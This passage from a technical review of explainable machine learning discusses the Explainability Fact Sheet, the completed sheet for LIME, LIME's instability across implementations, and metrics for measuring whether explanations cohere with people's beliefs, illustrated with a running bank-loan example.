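People may also resist the correction. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) distinguishes between maintaining a mental model, where people keep or strengthen their beliefs, and building one, where new or contradictory information leads them to restructure it. Kulesza and colleagues cite a field study of office workers who used a system that predicted whether colleagues were available. When the workers saw evidence against their idea of how the system worked, they often tried to fit the evidence into that idea. *What's the Difference?* (2026) reports an experiment on self-diagnosis in which advice that confirmed people's own diagnosis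 raised their confidence substantially, while contradictory advice barely lowered it on average. But many participants did change their diagnosis after a contradiction, so they were not simply ignoring it.

An explanation can also displace true beliefs. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, ran an experiment with 752 people who had relevant information that the AI lacked. Seeing the AI's reasoning, whether brief or extensive, made them trust it more and use their own information less. For example, a loan officer may know that an applicant repaid two loans last week, though the bank's records still show four active loans. An explanation that gave the four loans as the reason for a rejection would be sound, since the model used that number, but the officer would be right to keep believing there are two.

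## The Explainability Fact Sheet and its completed example for LIME

The usability criteria conflict, so anyone choosing an explanation method needs to know which ones it satisfies. Sokol and Flach designed the fact sheet to record this, along with technical and practical information about the method. Coherence is one of its 36 entries.

Sokol and Flach built the form from criteria in the research literature. They collected criteria that papers in computer science and the social sciences propose outright, and extracted others that papers introducing new explanation methods apply without stating. They then merged similar ideas that had different names and grouped the results by the reader's role, such as deploying a method, certifying it or receiving its explanations. They say they intervened only to group similar ideas, but deciding that two papers mean the same thing takes considerable judgement.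 They also don't describe how they searched for papers, so nobody could repeat the survey exactly.

The form follows several earlier formats for documenting machine-learning systems. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for data sets, which record details such as how and why people collected the data. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards for trained models in 2019, and IBM's FactSheets, from the same year, describe the capabilities, constraints and biases of whole AI services. Sokol and Flach apply the idea to explanation methods, which they think are easier for outsiders to document. Documenting a data set requires knowing how its makers collected it, and companies often treat AI services as trade secrets, but anyone who understands an explanation method or its code can write a sheet for it.

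### The 36 entries

| Dimension | Subject | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Functional (F1–F9) | Whether the method suits the task | Problem supervision level, problem type, explanation target, explanation breadth, computational complexity, applicable model class, relation to the predictive system, compatible feature types, caveats and assumptions |
| Operational (O1–O10) | How people use the method and what they need to know | Explanation family, explanatory medium, system interaction, explanation domain, data and model transparency, explanation audience, function of the explanation, causality vs. actionability, trust vs. performance, provenance |
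| Usability (U1–U11) | Qualities that matter to the explainee | Soundness, completeness, contextfullness, interactiveness, actionability, chronology, coherence, novelty, complexity, personalisation, parsimony |
| Safety (S1–S4) | Privacy, security and robustness | Information leakage, explanation misuse, explanation invariance, explanation quality |
| Validation (V1–V2) | Evidence that the method works | User studies, synthetic experiments |

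Most functional entries have short factual answers, which an engineer can use to rule out unsuitable methods. The supervision level describes how the model learned, for example from past loans labelled as repaid or defaulted. An explanation's breadth can be local, cohort or global. A cohort explanation might cover all applicants under 25.

Among the operational entries, "explanation family" has three possible answers: associations, such as feature attributions; contrasts, such as counterfactuals and prototypes; and causal mechanisms. "Data and model transparency" concerns whether people have to understand the model or its inputs. Sokol and Flach contrast a room's temperature, which anyone understands, with the squared sum of its temperature and height. The causality entry should warn readers if the explanations are not causal, as with the advice to apply from another device. "Trust vs. performance"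 covers any accuracy the bank gives up to get explanations, and "provenance" records whether an explanation comes from the model, the data or both.

The safety entries cover harm that explanations can do. Sokol's course slides, *Taxonomy of Explainable ML*, give the example of a refused applicant who learns that the bank would have approved someone older than 30. The explanation includes a note that this threshold applies to people who earn more than £25,000. The applicant now knows two of the model's thresholds, which is information leakage, and might "round up" their income next time, which is misuse. The contextfullness criterion requires this kind of note, so in this case meeting a usability criterion makes the safety problem worse.

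Explanation invariance covers stability and consistency. A method is stable if it always gives the same explanation for the same model and input. It is consistent if it gives similar explanations for similar cases, and comparable explanations of one case across different models trained on the same data. Sokol and Flach want consistency because they think explanations should ideally reflect the phenomenon rather than quirks of one model. But consistency can conflict with soundness. If the bank retrained its model and the new version relied on income instead of the device, a sound explanation would have to change.

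"Explanation quality" concerns whether the model was confident in its prediction and was trained on enough similar cases. An explanation of a poor prediction is unlikely to be sensible. For validation, Sokol and Flach advise researchers not to make participants choose a best explanation if they find none useful.

Entries can be quantitative or qualitative. Sokol and Flach call an entry quantitative if someone can measure it or answer it definitively, such as running time or whether a method works with any model. Qualitative entries need a discussion or a user study. Coherence is qualitative, and in the slides Sokol uses it as the example of a property with no unique answer.

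### Fact sheet, work sheet and checklist

Researchers can fill in the form as a work sheet while developing a method, to find weaknesses early. Once the method is finished, the form serves as a fact sheet. A bank could use it to compare LIME with a counterfactual method under the same headings. Auditors and regulators can use it as a checklist, which Sokol and Flach compare to the list a surgical team uses to account for every instrument after an operation. The comparison suits factual entries, such as compatible feature types, better than it suits coherence, which requires judgment.

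They also recommend stating whether each entry describes the method in theory, a particular implementation or a mixture. In the slides, Sokol ticks actionability for counterfactual explanations because a counterfactual can name something the applicant can change. But the explanation in the slides' running example tells a refused applicant that the bank would have accepted them if they had been ten years younger. The tick makes sense as a description of what the method can do in theory, but an implementation that doesn't know which features people can change may still produce useless advice.

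Sokol also ticks soundness, parsimony, interactiveness and personalisation, gives completeness a cross, and leaves coherence unmarked. The tick for personalisation refers to letting the user choose the alternative that the explanation considers. This gives the applicant some control but doesn't provide the system with their beliefs, so it doesn't meet the fact sheet's definition of coherence.

### How LIME explains a prediction

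The completed example covers LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method, and more than 21,000 papers had cited theirs by January 2025, according to Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*

LIME builds its surrogate for one prediction in five steps:

1. Describe the input with features that people can read. For a text these are its words, and for a picture they are patches of similar pixels. For a loan application they could be statements such as "has more than three active loans". In this description, *x*′, every feature has the value 1.
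2. Create variations, *z*′, by switching some of the features to 0, which means deleting a word, greying out a patch or replacing a value in the application.
3. Turn each variation back into a full input, *z*, and record the model's output, *f*(*z*).
4. Give each variation a weight that gets smaller the more it differs from the original.
5. Fit a linear model with few features to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

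Ribeiro and colleagues express the goal as an optimisation problem:

*ξ*(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ *L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + *Ω*(*g*) ]

Here *G* is a family of simple models, *L* is the error of the simple model *g* near the input, and *Ω* is a penalty for complexity. For linear models, the error is

*L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

and the weights are

πₓ(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / *σ*²)

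where *D* is a distance and *σ* sets how quickly the weights fall. The penalty is infinite for a model with more than *K* features and zero otherwise, so it works as a strict limit on length. Finding the best *K* features exactly would take too long. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore choose them with Lasso, a form of regression that drops weak features, and then fit the coefficients by least squares.

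Suppose the bank explains its model's probability of refusal with just two readable features, so a program can try every combination instead of sampling. The distance between two lists of zeros and ones is the square root of the number of places where they differ, and *σ* is 1.5.

| More than three loans | Same device | Model's probability of refusal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.90 | 1.00 |
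| No | Yes | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Yes | No | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| No | No | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The best-fitting linear model is 0.26 + 0.26 × loans + 0.36 × device. So around this application, having more than three loans adds about 26 percentage points to the probability of refusal, and the device adds about 36. If the bank limited the explanation to one feature (*K* = 1), the loan officer would see only the device, the reason they least expected.

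LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any type of model. Using 5,000 samples, it took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees. Explaining one image classification took about ten minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues describe two limits. The presence or absence of image patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", because the tone covers the whole picture. And if the model is far from linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear surrogate.

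### The completed sheet

Sokol and Flach filled in all 36 entries for LIME themselves. Many of the answers are useful to an engineer. For example, the bank would learn that the official software fits a regression, so it can explain a classifier only if the classifier outputs probabilities. The usability answers are mostly negative.

| Criterion | Answer for LIME |
|---|---|
| Soundness | Three error measurements to make, without values |
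| Completeness | Explanations do not extend beyond the case |
| Contextfullness | Not applicable |
| Interactiveness | Static, although technical users can redefine the readable features |
| Actionability | Gives a factor's importance but cannot quantify its effect |
| Chronology | Not taken into account |
| Coherence | Not modelled |
| Novelty | Not considered |
| Complexity | Adjustable only through the readable features |
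| Personalisation | Not possible |
| Parsimony | Feature selection for tables, and optionally a limit on words for text |

Some of these answers are debatable. Sokol and Flach mark contextfullness as not applicable because LIME's explanations don't generalise, but their definition includes making clear that a local explanation is only local. The actionability answer also seems too strong, because the coefficient of 0.26 estimates how far the probability of refusal would fall without the extra loans, not whether the bank would then approve the loan.

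To measure soundness, Sokol and Flach specify the mean squared error between the surrogate and the model around the input, around the nearest point where the model's decision changes, and across the whole data set. In the two-feature example, the weighted error around the input is about 0.0006, which corresponds to a typical error of 2.4 percentage points. The surrogate could be much less accurate across all applicants, because LIME fits it to the model's behaviour near the input.

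The sheet gives no values for any of these errors. The paper on *bLIMEy*, a framework for building variants of LIME, had described the same three aims as competing objectives and left measures for them to future work (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019). A more basic reason for the omission is that the errors depend on the model, the data and the settings, so LIME as a method has no single value for any of them. A sheet for the bank's own installation could include them. According to LIME's official documentation, the software already returns one relevant measure with every explanation, an *R*² score, which is the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. In the example it is 0.99.

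The coherence entry is a single sentence stating that LIME explanations do not model coherence. This describes the design correctly, because LIME contains no information about the explainee, but it doesn't show how often the explanations agree with what people believe. Two banks could read the same entry even if one bank's officers found nearly every explanation reasonable and the other's found most of them strange. A reader at least learns from the soundness entry what to measure, whereas the coherence entry doesn't specify whose beliefs matter or how to compare an explanation with them.

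Sokol and Flach could have used evidence from Ribeiro and colleagues, who expected people to accept or reject predictions by comparing explanations with their knowledge of the subject. Two of the user studies by Ribeiro and colleagues depend on this. Both used a classifier that sorts online messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94.0% of test messages, but partly because of words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them about atheism. On newly collected web pages, its accuracy was only 57.3%. A second version, trained after the researchers removed many such words, did worse on the original test (88.6%) but better on the new pages (69.0%).

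In one study, people who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning compared explanations of the two classifiers and chose the one they thought would work better in the real world. Each version of the study had 100 participants, and most chose correctly. In the other study, participants deleted words that seemed irrelevant from the worse classifier, which the researchers then retrained. Three rounds took participants just under 11 minutes, and the classifier became much better on the new pages. The explanations were useful because they conflicted with what people knew about religion. The validation entry lists both studies, but nothing in the coherence entry shows that they are relevant to it.

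The sheet also contains no measured results, even in its validation entries. In one of the simulated tests, Ribeiro and colleagues explained models that used at most ten features for any input, so they knew which features mattered. LIME found more than 90% of those features on average. This is evidence of soundness, but Sokol and Flach mention only that the test took place. The entry on computational complexity describes LIME's steps but omits the running times from the original paper.

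### Instability

The sheet is most informative about invariance. Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because variations far from the input get little weight, but Sokol and Flach warn that its explanations may be unstable. LIME fits its surrogate to random samples, so two runs on the same input can give different coefficients, and nobody has established how many samples would prevent this.

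Tabular data adds another source of randomness. The official software sorts a number such as income into a bin, and each sample records only the bin. The bank's model needs a specific income, so the software draws one at random from the bin. According to the fact sheet, every value in the bin is equally likely, but Sokol and colleagues had described a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges, and the code does use a normal distribution. The fact sheet's error is small, but it shows that even specialists can get an implementation detail wrong when they fill in the form.

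The warning still applies to the current software. The newest version on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, is 0.2.0.1, released on 26 June 2020, five months after Sokol and Flach presented the sheet. According to the documentation, LIME doesn't fix the random seed by default, so an auditor who reruns the bank's explanation may get a different one. Fixing the seed makes the explanation repeatable, but another seed could still have ranked the features differently.

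The documentation also shows that the software selects features differently from the paper. The software uses Lasso only if the user asks for it. By default, it adds features one at a time for explanations of up to six features, and keeps those with the largest weights for longer explanations. A fact sheet based only on the paper would therefore describe the software's feature selection incorrectly.

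Sokol and Flach also warn that the samples LIME draws for tabular data resemble the whole data set more than the neighbourhood of the case being explained. By default, the software divides each numerical feature into quartile bins and samples them in proportion to their frequency in the training data. With four such features, only about one sample in 256, or about 20 out of 5,000, would match the applicant's bins on all four. The weights are supposed to correct for this, but how well they do so depends heavily on *σ*.

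The official default for *σ* is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, or 1.5 for four columns. DIANNA's *lime_tabular*, which runs the official software inside another toolkit, sets it to 25 whatever the number of columns. By the formula in the original paper, a sample that differs from the applicant on all four features gets a weight of 0.17 with the official default and 0.99 with DIANNA's, so DIANNA's explanation of a small table would hardly be local. But Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *s-LIME* that the surrogate can degenerate as *σ* approaches zero. At 0.2, for example, changing a single feature reduces a sample's weight to less than a billionth, which leaves almost nothing to compare the original input with.

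Other versions of LIME use different numbers of samples. For tabular data, TrustyAI uses 300 by default, while the official software uses 5,000. For images, DEEL's version uses 150, while the official software uses 1,000. Random error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so 300 samples would give about four times the error of 5,000 if nothing else changed. TrustyAI also sets the random seed to 0 by default, so its users would probably see the same explanation every time and have less reason to suspect that it depends on the sample. A fact sheet for LIME in general cannot cover all these versions, which supports Sokol and Flach's advice to separate a method from its implementations.

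Sokol and Flach's statement on the sheet that nobody had studied the consistency of LIME's explanations is also out of date. Knab and colleagues cite seven studies on instability, which they define broadly enough to include changes caused by small differences in the input or the underlying model. They sort the known problems with LIME into locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency, and describe many variants that try to fix them. None of these categories is about agreement with the explainee's beliefs. Researchers seem to have worked mainly on problems they can measure without asking people what they believe.

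### Objections and replies

Sokol and Flach anticipate most of the obvious objections, including that the entries overlap. They reply that similar entries describe a method from different perspectives, some technical and some social, and that the detail lets the form cover readable models as well as separate explanation methods. Readers, they add, can browse the headings and skip what they don't need. This is reasonable, but the overlap leads to repetition. On the LIME sheet, the answer under both "system interaction" and "interactiveness" is that the explanations are static visualisations.

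Completing 36 entries also takes a lot of work, as Sokol and Flach concede. They suggest filling in the form gradually, using it during development and letting other researchers contribute. Nobody has to complete every entry, but blank entries make the sheets harder to compare, because a method with a blank coherence entry could be better or worse than one whose creators admit they did not consider coherence.

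A further objection is that developers would be assessing their own methods. Sokol and Flach think the people who design and implement a method are best suited to describe it and would benefit most from doing so, but these people also have an interest in describing it favourably. Sokol and Flach made the sheets voluntary because they could not enforce a standard and worried that enforcement might slow research. They leave standards to bodies such as the engineering association IEEE. Their main safeguard is to keep the sheets online, where other people can review and correct them. The LIME sheet was not a self-assessment, since Sokol and Flach did not create LIME, but they had helped to create bLIMEy, which the sheet lists as both a variant and an implementation.

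The most important objection for coherence is that some entries have no correct answer. Sokol and Flach reply that a qualitative discussion is still valuable because it clarifies a quality that would otherwise go unmeasured. For instance, a developer who explains how they validated a method helps readers judge whether it suits their purpose. This is a good defence of entries that contain a discussion, but the LIME sheet's coherence entry has none. A short account of the religion studies would have been more useful, even without a score.

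Sokol and Flach also argue that a list like theirs could have prevented some of LIME's problems. This is plausible for instability, because a developer who reached that entry could test for it by running the program twice. The coherence entry seems less likely to have changed LIME, because a developer could answer it truthfully in one sentence and leave the program as it was. The completed sheet is weak evidence for their claim, because they wrote it after other researchers had found the problems.

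### Further sheets and outside use

Sokol and Flach said they were preparing sheets for other popular methods, with a counterfactual method by Sandra Wachter and colleagues next. They planned to publish these on a website where developers and users could submit their own, possibly with open peer review. It is unclear whether the website ever opened. Sokol's later slides present one completed sheet, for LIME, alongside the partial treatment of counterfactuals. *Making it easier to compare the tools for explainable AI*, an undated Partnership on AI article, describes the need such a website would have met. Its reviewers found no central database of explanation tools and had to gather information from papers, company blogs and code repositories.

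It is also unclear whether anyone outside the original group has completed the fact sheet. Its criteria have spread further, most visibly into Nauta and colleagues' Co-12 list. Borrowing a criterion is much easier than completing a fact sheet because it doesn't require assessing a particular method.

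## How coherence is measured for different kinds of explanation

LIME's completed fact sheet contains no measurement of coherence, but a developer could choose from many metrics. They differ mainly in what they compare the explanation with: the explainee's expectations, an annotator's outline, the records of past customers or the output of another explanation method.

### Two reviews of the metrics

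In May 2021, Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers from twelve conferences for words such as "explain" and "interpret". They found 606 papers from 2014 to 2020. After they removed workshop papers, tutorials and irrelevant work, 361 remained, of which 312 introduced an explanation method. Of these 312, 58% included quantitative evaluation. But 73 papers, or about 40% of those that did, measured only one of the twelve Co-12 properties, often coherence.

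Dembinsky and colleagues searched for metrics instead of explanation methods. Their database search, last run in January 2025, found 673 articles, but only six proposed a metric that the review could include. They used the search mainly to find surveys, then followed the surveys' references back to the original proposals. Those references supplied 317 of the review's 362 sources, and a manual search supplied 39.

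Of the 12 groups of metrics linked to plausibility, only one compares explanations with a record of what people expect. It is the largest of all 41 groups, with 119 sources, while the median group has five. Only 69 of those 119 sources use human annotations. The other 50 use synthetic data, where researchers know which features determine the label because they created the data. Comparing explanations with those features tests faithfulness, provided the model has learned the intended rule.

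The remaining 11 plausibility groups rely on general assumptions about what people find reasonable. For example, one measures whether a heatmap forms a compact area, and another measures whether the heatmaps for "dog" and "car" differ on the same picture. The assumptions are sensible, but an explanation could satisfy all of them and still surprise the loan officer.

In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) left out coherence when they adapted the Co-12 list to explanations of a model's uncertainty. They kept only four properties and dropped the others because those eight depend on the application or on users, or raise conceptual problems.

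### Rankings of features

For a feature attribution, the usual metric is the rank correlation between the explanation and an expected order. Spearman's version uses the difference *d* between each feature's two places:

*ρ* = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of features. The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones.

| Feature | Place in the true attribution | Place the officer expects | *d* | *d*² |
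|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device used to apply | 1 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| Number of active loans | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Income | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Age | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so *ρ* = 1 − 72/60 = −0.2. A false explanation that lists the features in the officer's order has no differences and scores 1.

This score measures how well an attribution matches the beliefs of whoever supplied the expected order. The true attribution scores −0.4 against the applicant's list and 1 against the auditor's.

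One prediction with so few features is also weak evidence. Of the 24 possible orders, four score at least 0.8, so an explanation method that ordered the features at random would score that high one time in six. The bank would need to average the scores over many applications, and the officer would need to give an expected order for each application or one order for all of them.

Other formulas give different results for the same two lists. Kendall's *τ* is the number of pairs of features that both lists put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The officer and the explanation agree on three pairs and disagree on three, so *τ* = 0. One can also compare only the top *K* features by dividing the number in both top-*K* sets by the number in at least one. This overlap is 0 for *K* = 1, 1/3 for *K* = 2, 1/2 for *K* = 3, and 1 for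 *K* = 4, where both sets contain all four features. *MCIR* (2026) defines disagreement as (1 − *τ*)/2 for whole rankings and as one minus the overlap for the top *K*. It uses both measures to compare two sets of scores from its own attribution method, but they work equally well when one of the lists comes from a person.

Rankings don't show how large the scores are. If the device's score were −0.29 instead of −0.35, the device would drop to second place and *ρ* would rise from −0.2 to 0.4, although the explanation would hardly have changed. A ranking by size also doesn't show whether a score counts for or against the applicant. If the explanation counted the active loans in the applicant's favour with a score of the same size, *ρ* would stay the same, even though the officer would find the explanation absurd.

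Long lists cause a further problem. Nauta and colleagues mention criticism that Kendall's *τ* can mislead at the tail end of a distribution. Suppose a model uses 40 features, of which three matter and 37 have scores close to zero. Those 37 form 666 of the 780 pairs, so 85% of the result depends on the order of unimportant features. Top-*K* overlap avoids this problem but requires choosing *K*.

### Heatmaps and annotated regions

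Researchers usually judge the coherence of a heatmap by comparing it with a region that someone has marked in the picture. For intersection over union (IoU), they choose a threshold and treat every pixel above it as highlighted. They then divide the number of pixels that are both highlighted and inside the marked region by the number that are highlighted, inside the region, or both.

Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels and an annotator's outline of a dog contains 2,000 of them.

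| Highlighted area | Pixels inside the outline | Pixels outside | IoU | Share of highlighted pixels inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog's head | 400 | 0 | 400/2,000 = 0.20 | 100% |
| Half the dog and some grass | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000/2,500 = 0.40 | 67% |
| The whole picture | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,000/10,000 = 0.20 | 20% |

A heatmap that marks only the head is a reasonable explanation of the label "dog", but its IoU is no better than if it marked the whole image. The share of the marked area that falls inside the dog's outline distinguishes the two, because it is 100% for the head and lower for the whole image. However, it is also 100% for a heatmap that marks a single patch of fur.

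The pointing game, which also appeared in the study of brain scans, needs no threshold because it uses only the heatmap's highest point. If that point is on the dog's ear, it counts as a hit even if most of the remaining colour is on the grass. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and Dembinsky and colleagues warn that a method that always points at the centre can score well. A pointing-game result therefore means little without that method's score on the same pictures.

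All these metrics use annotators' judgements as the standard, so the results depend on what the annotators were asked. Some data sets contain the regions that people considered relevant to a decision. Many others contain outlines made for a different purpose, such as training programs to locate objects. Such an outline shows where the dog is, and researchers assume that a model should rely on that region, an assumption that fails for the husky in the snow. There is also little reason to expect a match when the model has misclassified the picture, so some researchers include only correct and confident predictions.

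The study of contrastive training by Arrighi and colleagues illustrates how easily people can misread these scores. The study used photographs in 50 categories with detailed outlines. The averages for GradCAM heatmaps were as follows, each with its reported standard deviation.

| Training method | Pointing game | Share of attribution inside the outline |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (cross-entropy) | 0.84 ± 0.37 | 0.63 ± 0.26 |
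| Supervised contrastive | 0.85 ± 0.36 | 0.68 ± 0.24 |
| Triplet loss | 0.67 ± 0.47 | 0.55 ± 0.27 |

Arrighi and colleagues conclude that the results vary too much to identify a best method. But each picture in the pointing game is either a hit or a miss, so results with 84% hits always have a standard deviation of 0.37. The reported figures therefore seem to describe the spread between individual pictures, not the uncertainty of the average. With 1,000 test pictures, for example, that uncertainty would be about 0.01. The first two methods would still be too close to tell apart, but the third would probably be worse.

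A human score on the same task helps to interpret a method's score. An IoU of 0.4 would look poor if two radiologists typically reached 0.8 with each other, but quite good if they reached only 0.45. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) describes a chest X-ray benchmark by Saporta and colleagues in which all seven heatmap methods did significantly worse than radiologists.

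### Text explanations

The oldest metrics for text come from machine translation and summarisation. They count the words an explanation shares with a reference text. ROUGE mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the explanation, and BLEU how much of the explanation appears in the reference.

Suppose a credit expert wrote the reference "You have too many active loans". The table uses the simplest version of each idea, which counts single words.

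| Explanation | Share of the reference's words it contains | Share of its own words found in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| "You do not have too many active loans" | 6/6 = 1.00 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| "You have too many active phones" | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| "Your existing debts are excessive" | 0/6 = 0 | 0/5 = 0 |

The third explanation scores zero even though it is the only one that agrees with the expert, while the first contradicts the expert and scores very well. Fuller versions of the metric also count pairs of adjacent words, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the first explanation still contains four of the reference's five pairs and the third contains none. Newer metrics accept synonyms or compare meanings, which would do more to raise the third explanation's score than to lower the first's.

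Nauta and colleagues add that ROUGE and BLEU scores correlate with people's judgements of fluency. A high score could therefore mean that an explanation reads well, gives the expected reason, or both. Either way, the score compares the explanation with one writer's text. If that writer explained why the bank should refuse the loan, that text is not evidence of why the model refused it.

Consistency tests address the problem of negation by using a language model to classify whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Applying this to each pair of statements within an explanation tests its internal coherence. An explanation with four statements has six pairs, so a single contradiction would give it a score of 5/6, or 0.83. But a false explanation whose statements are consistent can easily pass, as the earlier one about four active loans and their repayments would.

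To test coherence with the officer's beliefs, the evaluator would have to write those beliefs down and compare each one with every statement in the explanation. Ten beliefs and a four-statement explanation make 40 pairs. If the language model wrongly labelled 5% of them as contradictions, it would produce two false alarms per explanation on average. Most pairs would also be unrelated, such as "phones reveal nothing about default" and "you have four active loans", so finding no contradictions would be weak evidence that the officer expected the explanation.

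### Finding the intruder among a concept's examples

If a data set has labels for parts such as beaks and wings, a program can measure how well a concept's image patches match one of those parts. If it doesn't, researchers can test whether people see what the patches have in common.

Jonathan Chang and colleagues introduced the test in 2009 to study topic models, which group words that tend to occur in the same documents. They showed people several words from one topic and one unrelated word, and asked which word didn't belong. In 2019, Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues used the same idea to test a method that automatically finds visual concepts by grouping similar pieces of pictures. Their participants had to find the piece that came from a different concept.

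Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, applied the test to features inside a small language model. They used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable kind of text.

Each question contained four short passages that activated a feature to a similar degree and an intruder that didn't activate it at all. Highlighting marked random words in the intruder and the words that activated the feature in the other four. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Across 56 features, people found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the passages activated the feature most strongly. If people either recognise the intruder or guess, the 65% means they recognised it in about 56% of questions. A third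 of the features scored over 80%, while one in seven scored below 30%.

The test also works with language models in place of people, but the results depend on the model. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, though they tended to rate features as slightly less interpretable. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, found only 27% of the intruders. Paulo and Belrose also tried a method that needs less computation, which measures whether passages lie close together in another network's representation of sentences, but its correlation with human scores was only 0.48.

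The human results need some caution because Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves, and people who build such tools are probably better at it than most. A person answered only 10 to 20 questions per feature on average. With ten questions, the standard error for a feature whose true score is 65% would be about 15 percentage points. The intruder's highlighting was random, so people may sometimes have spotted the intruder because its highlighting looked arbitrary, without understanding the feature.

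An intruder test doesn't need a reference explanation because it relies on participants' own sense of which things are alike. This is an advantage when nobody knows in advance what concepts a network has learned. But likeness is only part of coherence. If a concept consisted of five image patches of snow, people would easily notice a patch of fur among them. They still wouldn't expect snow to be the reason for the label "wolf".

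### Counterfactuals and real data

Metrics for counterfactual explanations usually measure whether the suggested case is realistic. Suppose a method tells a refused applicant that the bank would have approved a 19-year-old with no loans and an income of €150,000. Few such people exist, so the suggestion is hard to believe.

One method is to measure the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest real applicants whom the bank approved, after putting all features on a common scale. Some researchers divide this by the distance between the original applicant and the counterfactual. If the nearest approved applicant is 0.5 units from the counterfactual, which is 2 units from the original applicant, the ratio is 0.25. A lower ratio is better. Others estimate how common cases like the counterfactual are in the data, or use a program to check whether it is an outlier.

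Dembinsky and colleagues also describe a metric that uses autoencoders, networks that compress a record and then try to rebuild it. An autoencoder rebuilds records well if they resemble those it was trained on. The bank would train one on approved applicants and one on refused applicants, then give both the counterfactual *z*:

IM1 = ‖*z* − *Φ*ₐ(*z*)‖² / (‖*z* − *Φ*ᵣ(*z*)‖² + *ε*)

*Φ*ₐ(*z*) and *Φ*ᵣ(*z*) are the versions rebuilt by the autoencoders for approved and refused applicants, and *ε* is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the squared errors are 0.2 and 0.8, IM1 is about 0.25, meaning that the counterfactual looks much more like an approved applicant than a refused one. A second score, IM2, compares the version rebuilt by the approved-applicant autoencoder with one from an autoencoder trained on everyone:

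IM2 = ‖*Φ*(*z*) − *Φ*ₐ(*z*)‖² / (‖*z*‖₁ + *ε*)

Here *Φ* is the autoencoder for all applicants, and ‖*z*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the record. A low score suggests that the counterfactual fits both the data as a whole and the approved group. The bank must train extra networks to compute either score, and small changes to a record can affect the scores considerably.

A simpler method is to set constraints on what a counterfactual may suggest, such as no decrease in the applicant's age and no negative number of loans. The score is the share of counterfactuals that satisfy every constraint, so if two out of five break one, the score is 0.6. A more detailed version gives each change a penalty, which is infinite for becoming younger and higher for earning an extra €50,000 than an extra €5,000.

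None of these procedures involves consulting the applicant. Closeness to real data is measured against the bank's past customers, so realistic advice to a young applicant would score poorly if the bank had rarely lent to young people. Constraints depend on what the person who wrote them considers possible. A realistic record can also be hard to believe, as in Russell's example of the missed payment. Nauta and colleagues classify these metrics primarily under properties other than coherence, placing closeness to the training data under continuity and the difficulty of acting on the advice under context.

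Many counterfactual methods also search directly for suggestions that are close to real data. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a score is less informative when a method has already optimised for it; a good result then shows mainly that the search worked.

### Agreement between explanation methods

When there is no reference explanation, an explanation can be compared with another method's output instead. The formulas are the same as for a person's list, but the score no longer measures agreement with anyone's beliefs. Dembinsky and colleagues found 19 sources that proposed some version of this comparison. Some compare a new method with an established one, and others measure agreement among several methods.

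This works well only if established methods agree with each other, and they often don't. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a study of six methods on four benchmarks in which the median rank correlations were below 0.5. The study appears to be by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues, who, according to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair*, found that LIME, integrated gradients and a form of Shapley values frequently contradicted each other. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) adds that practitioners could not reliably resolve such disagreements. These three papers seem to rely largely on the same study, so they should not count as three separate findings.

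The disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that any of the methods is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that a comparison is informative only if the methods use the same baseline and the same way of changing the input, among other settings. Plain gradients measure the effect of a tiny change in a feature, while Shapley values measure the effect of replacing it, so there is little reason to expect them to rank features the same way. It would be more serious if one method gave different rankings when run repeatedly with the same settings. *GRANITE* (2026) also requires methods to be comparable, counting two attributions as disagreeing only if they explain the same behaviour with the same kind of score, and differ because of how they remove features or treat interactions between them. It then looks for groups of cases in which the methods agree.

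The choice of baseline could change the coherence score for the loan explanation. The true attribution compares the refused applicant with an approved applicant who used a different device. If the bank had chosen an approved applicant with the same device, the device would score zero because it didn't differ between them. Provided the other three features kept their order, the ranking would be loans, income, age and device, as the officer expected, and its Spearman correlation with the officer's list would be 1 instead of −0.2. Both attributions could be faithful, since they make different comparisons, so the bank could get a better coherence score without reporting anything false. However, only the first attribution would show the officer that the model uses the device.

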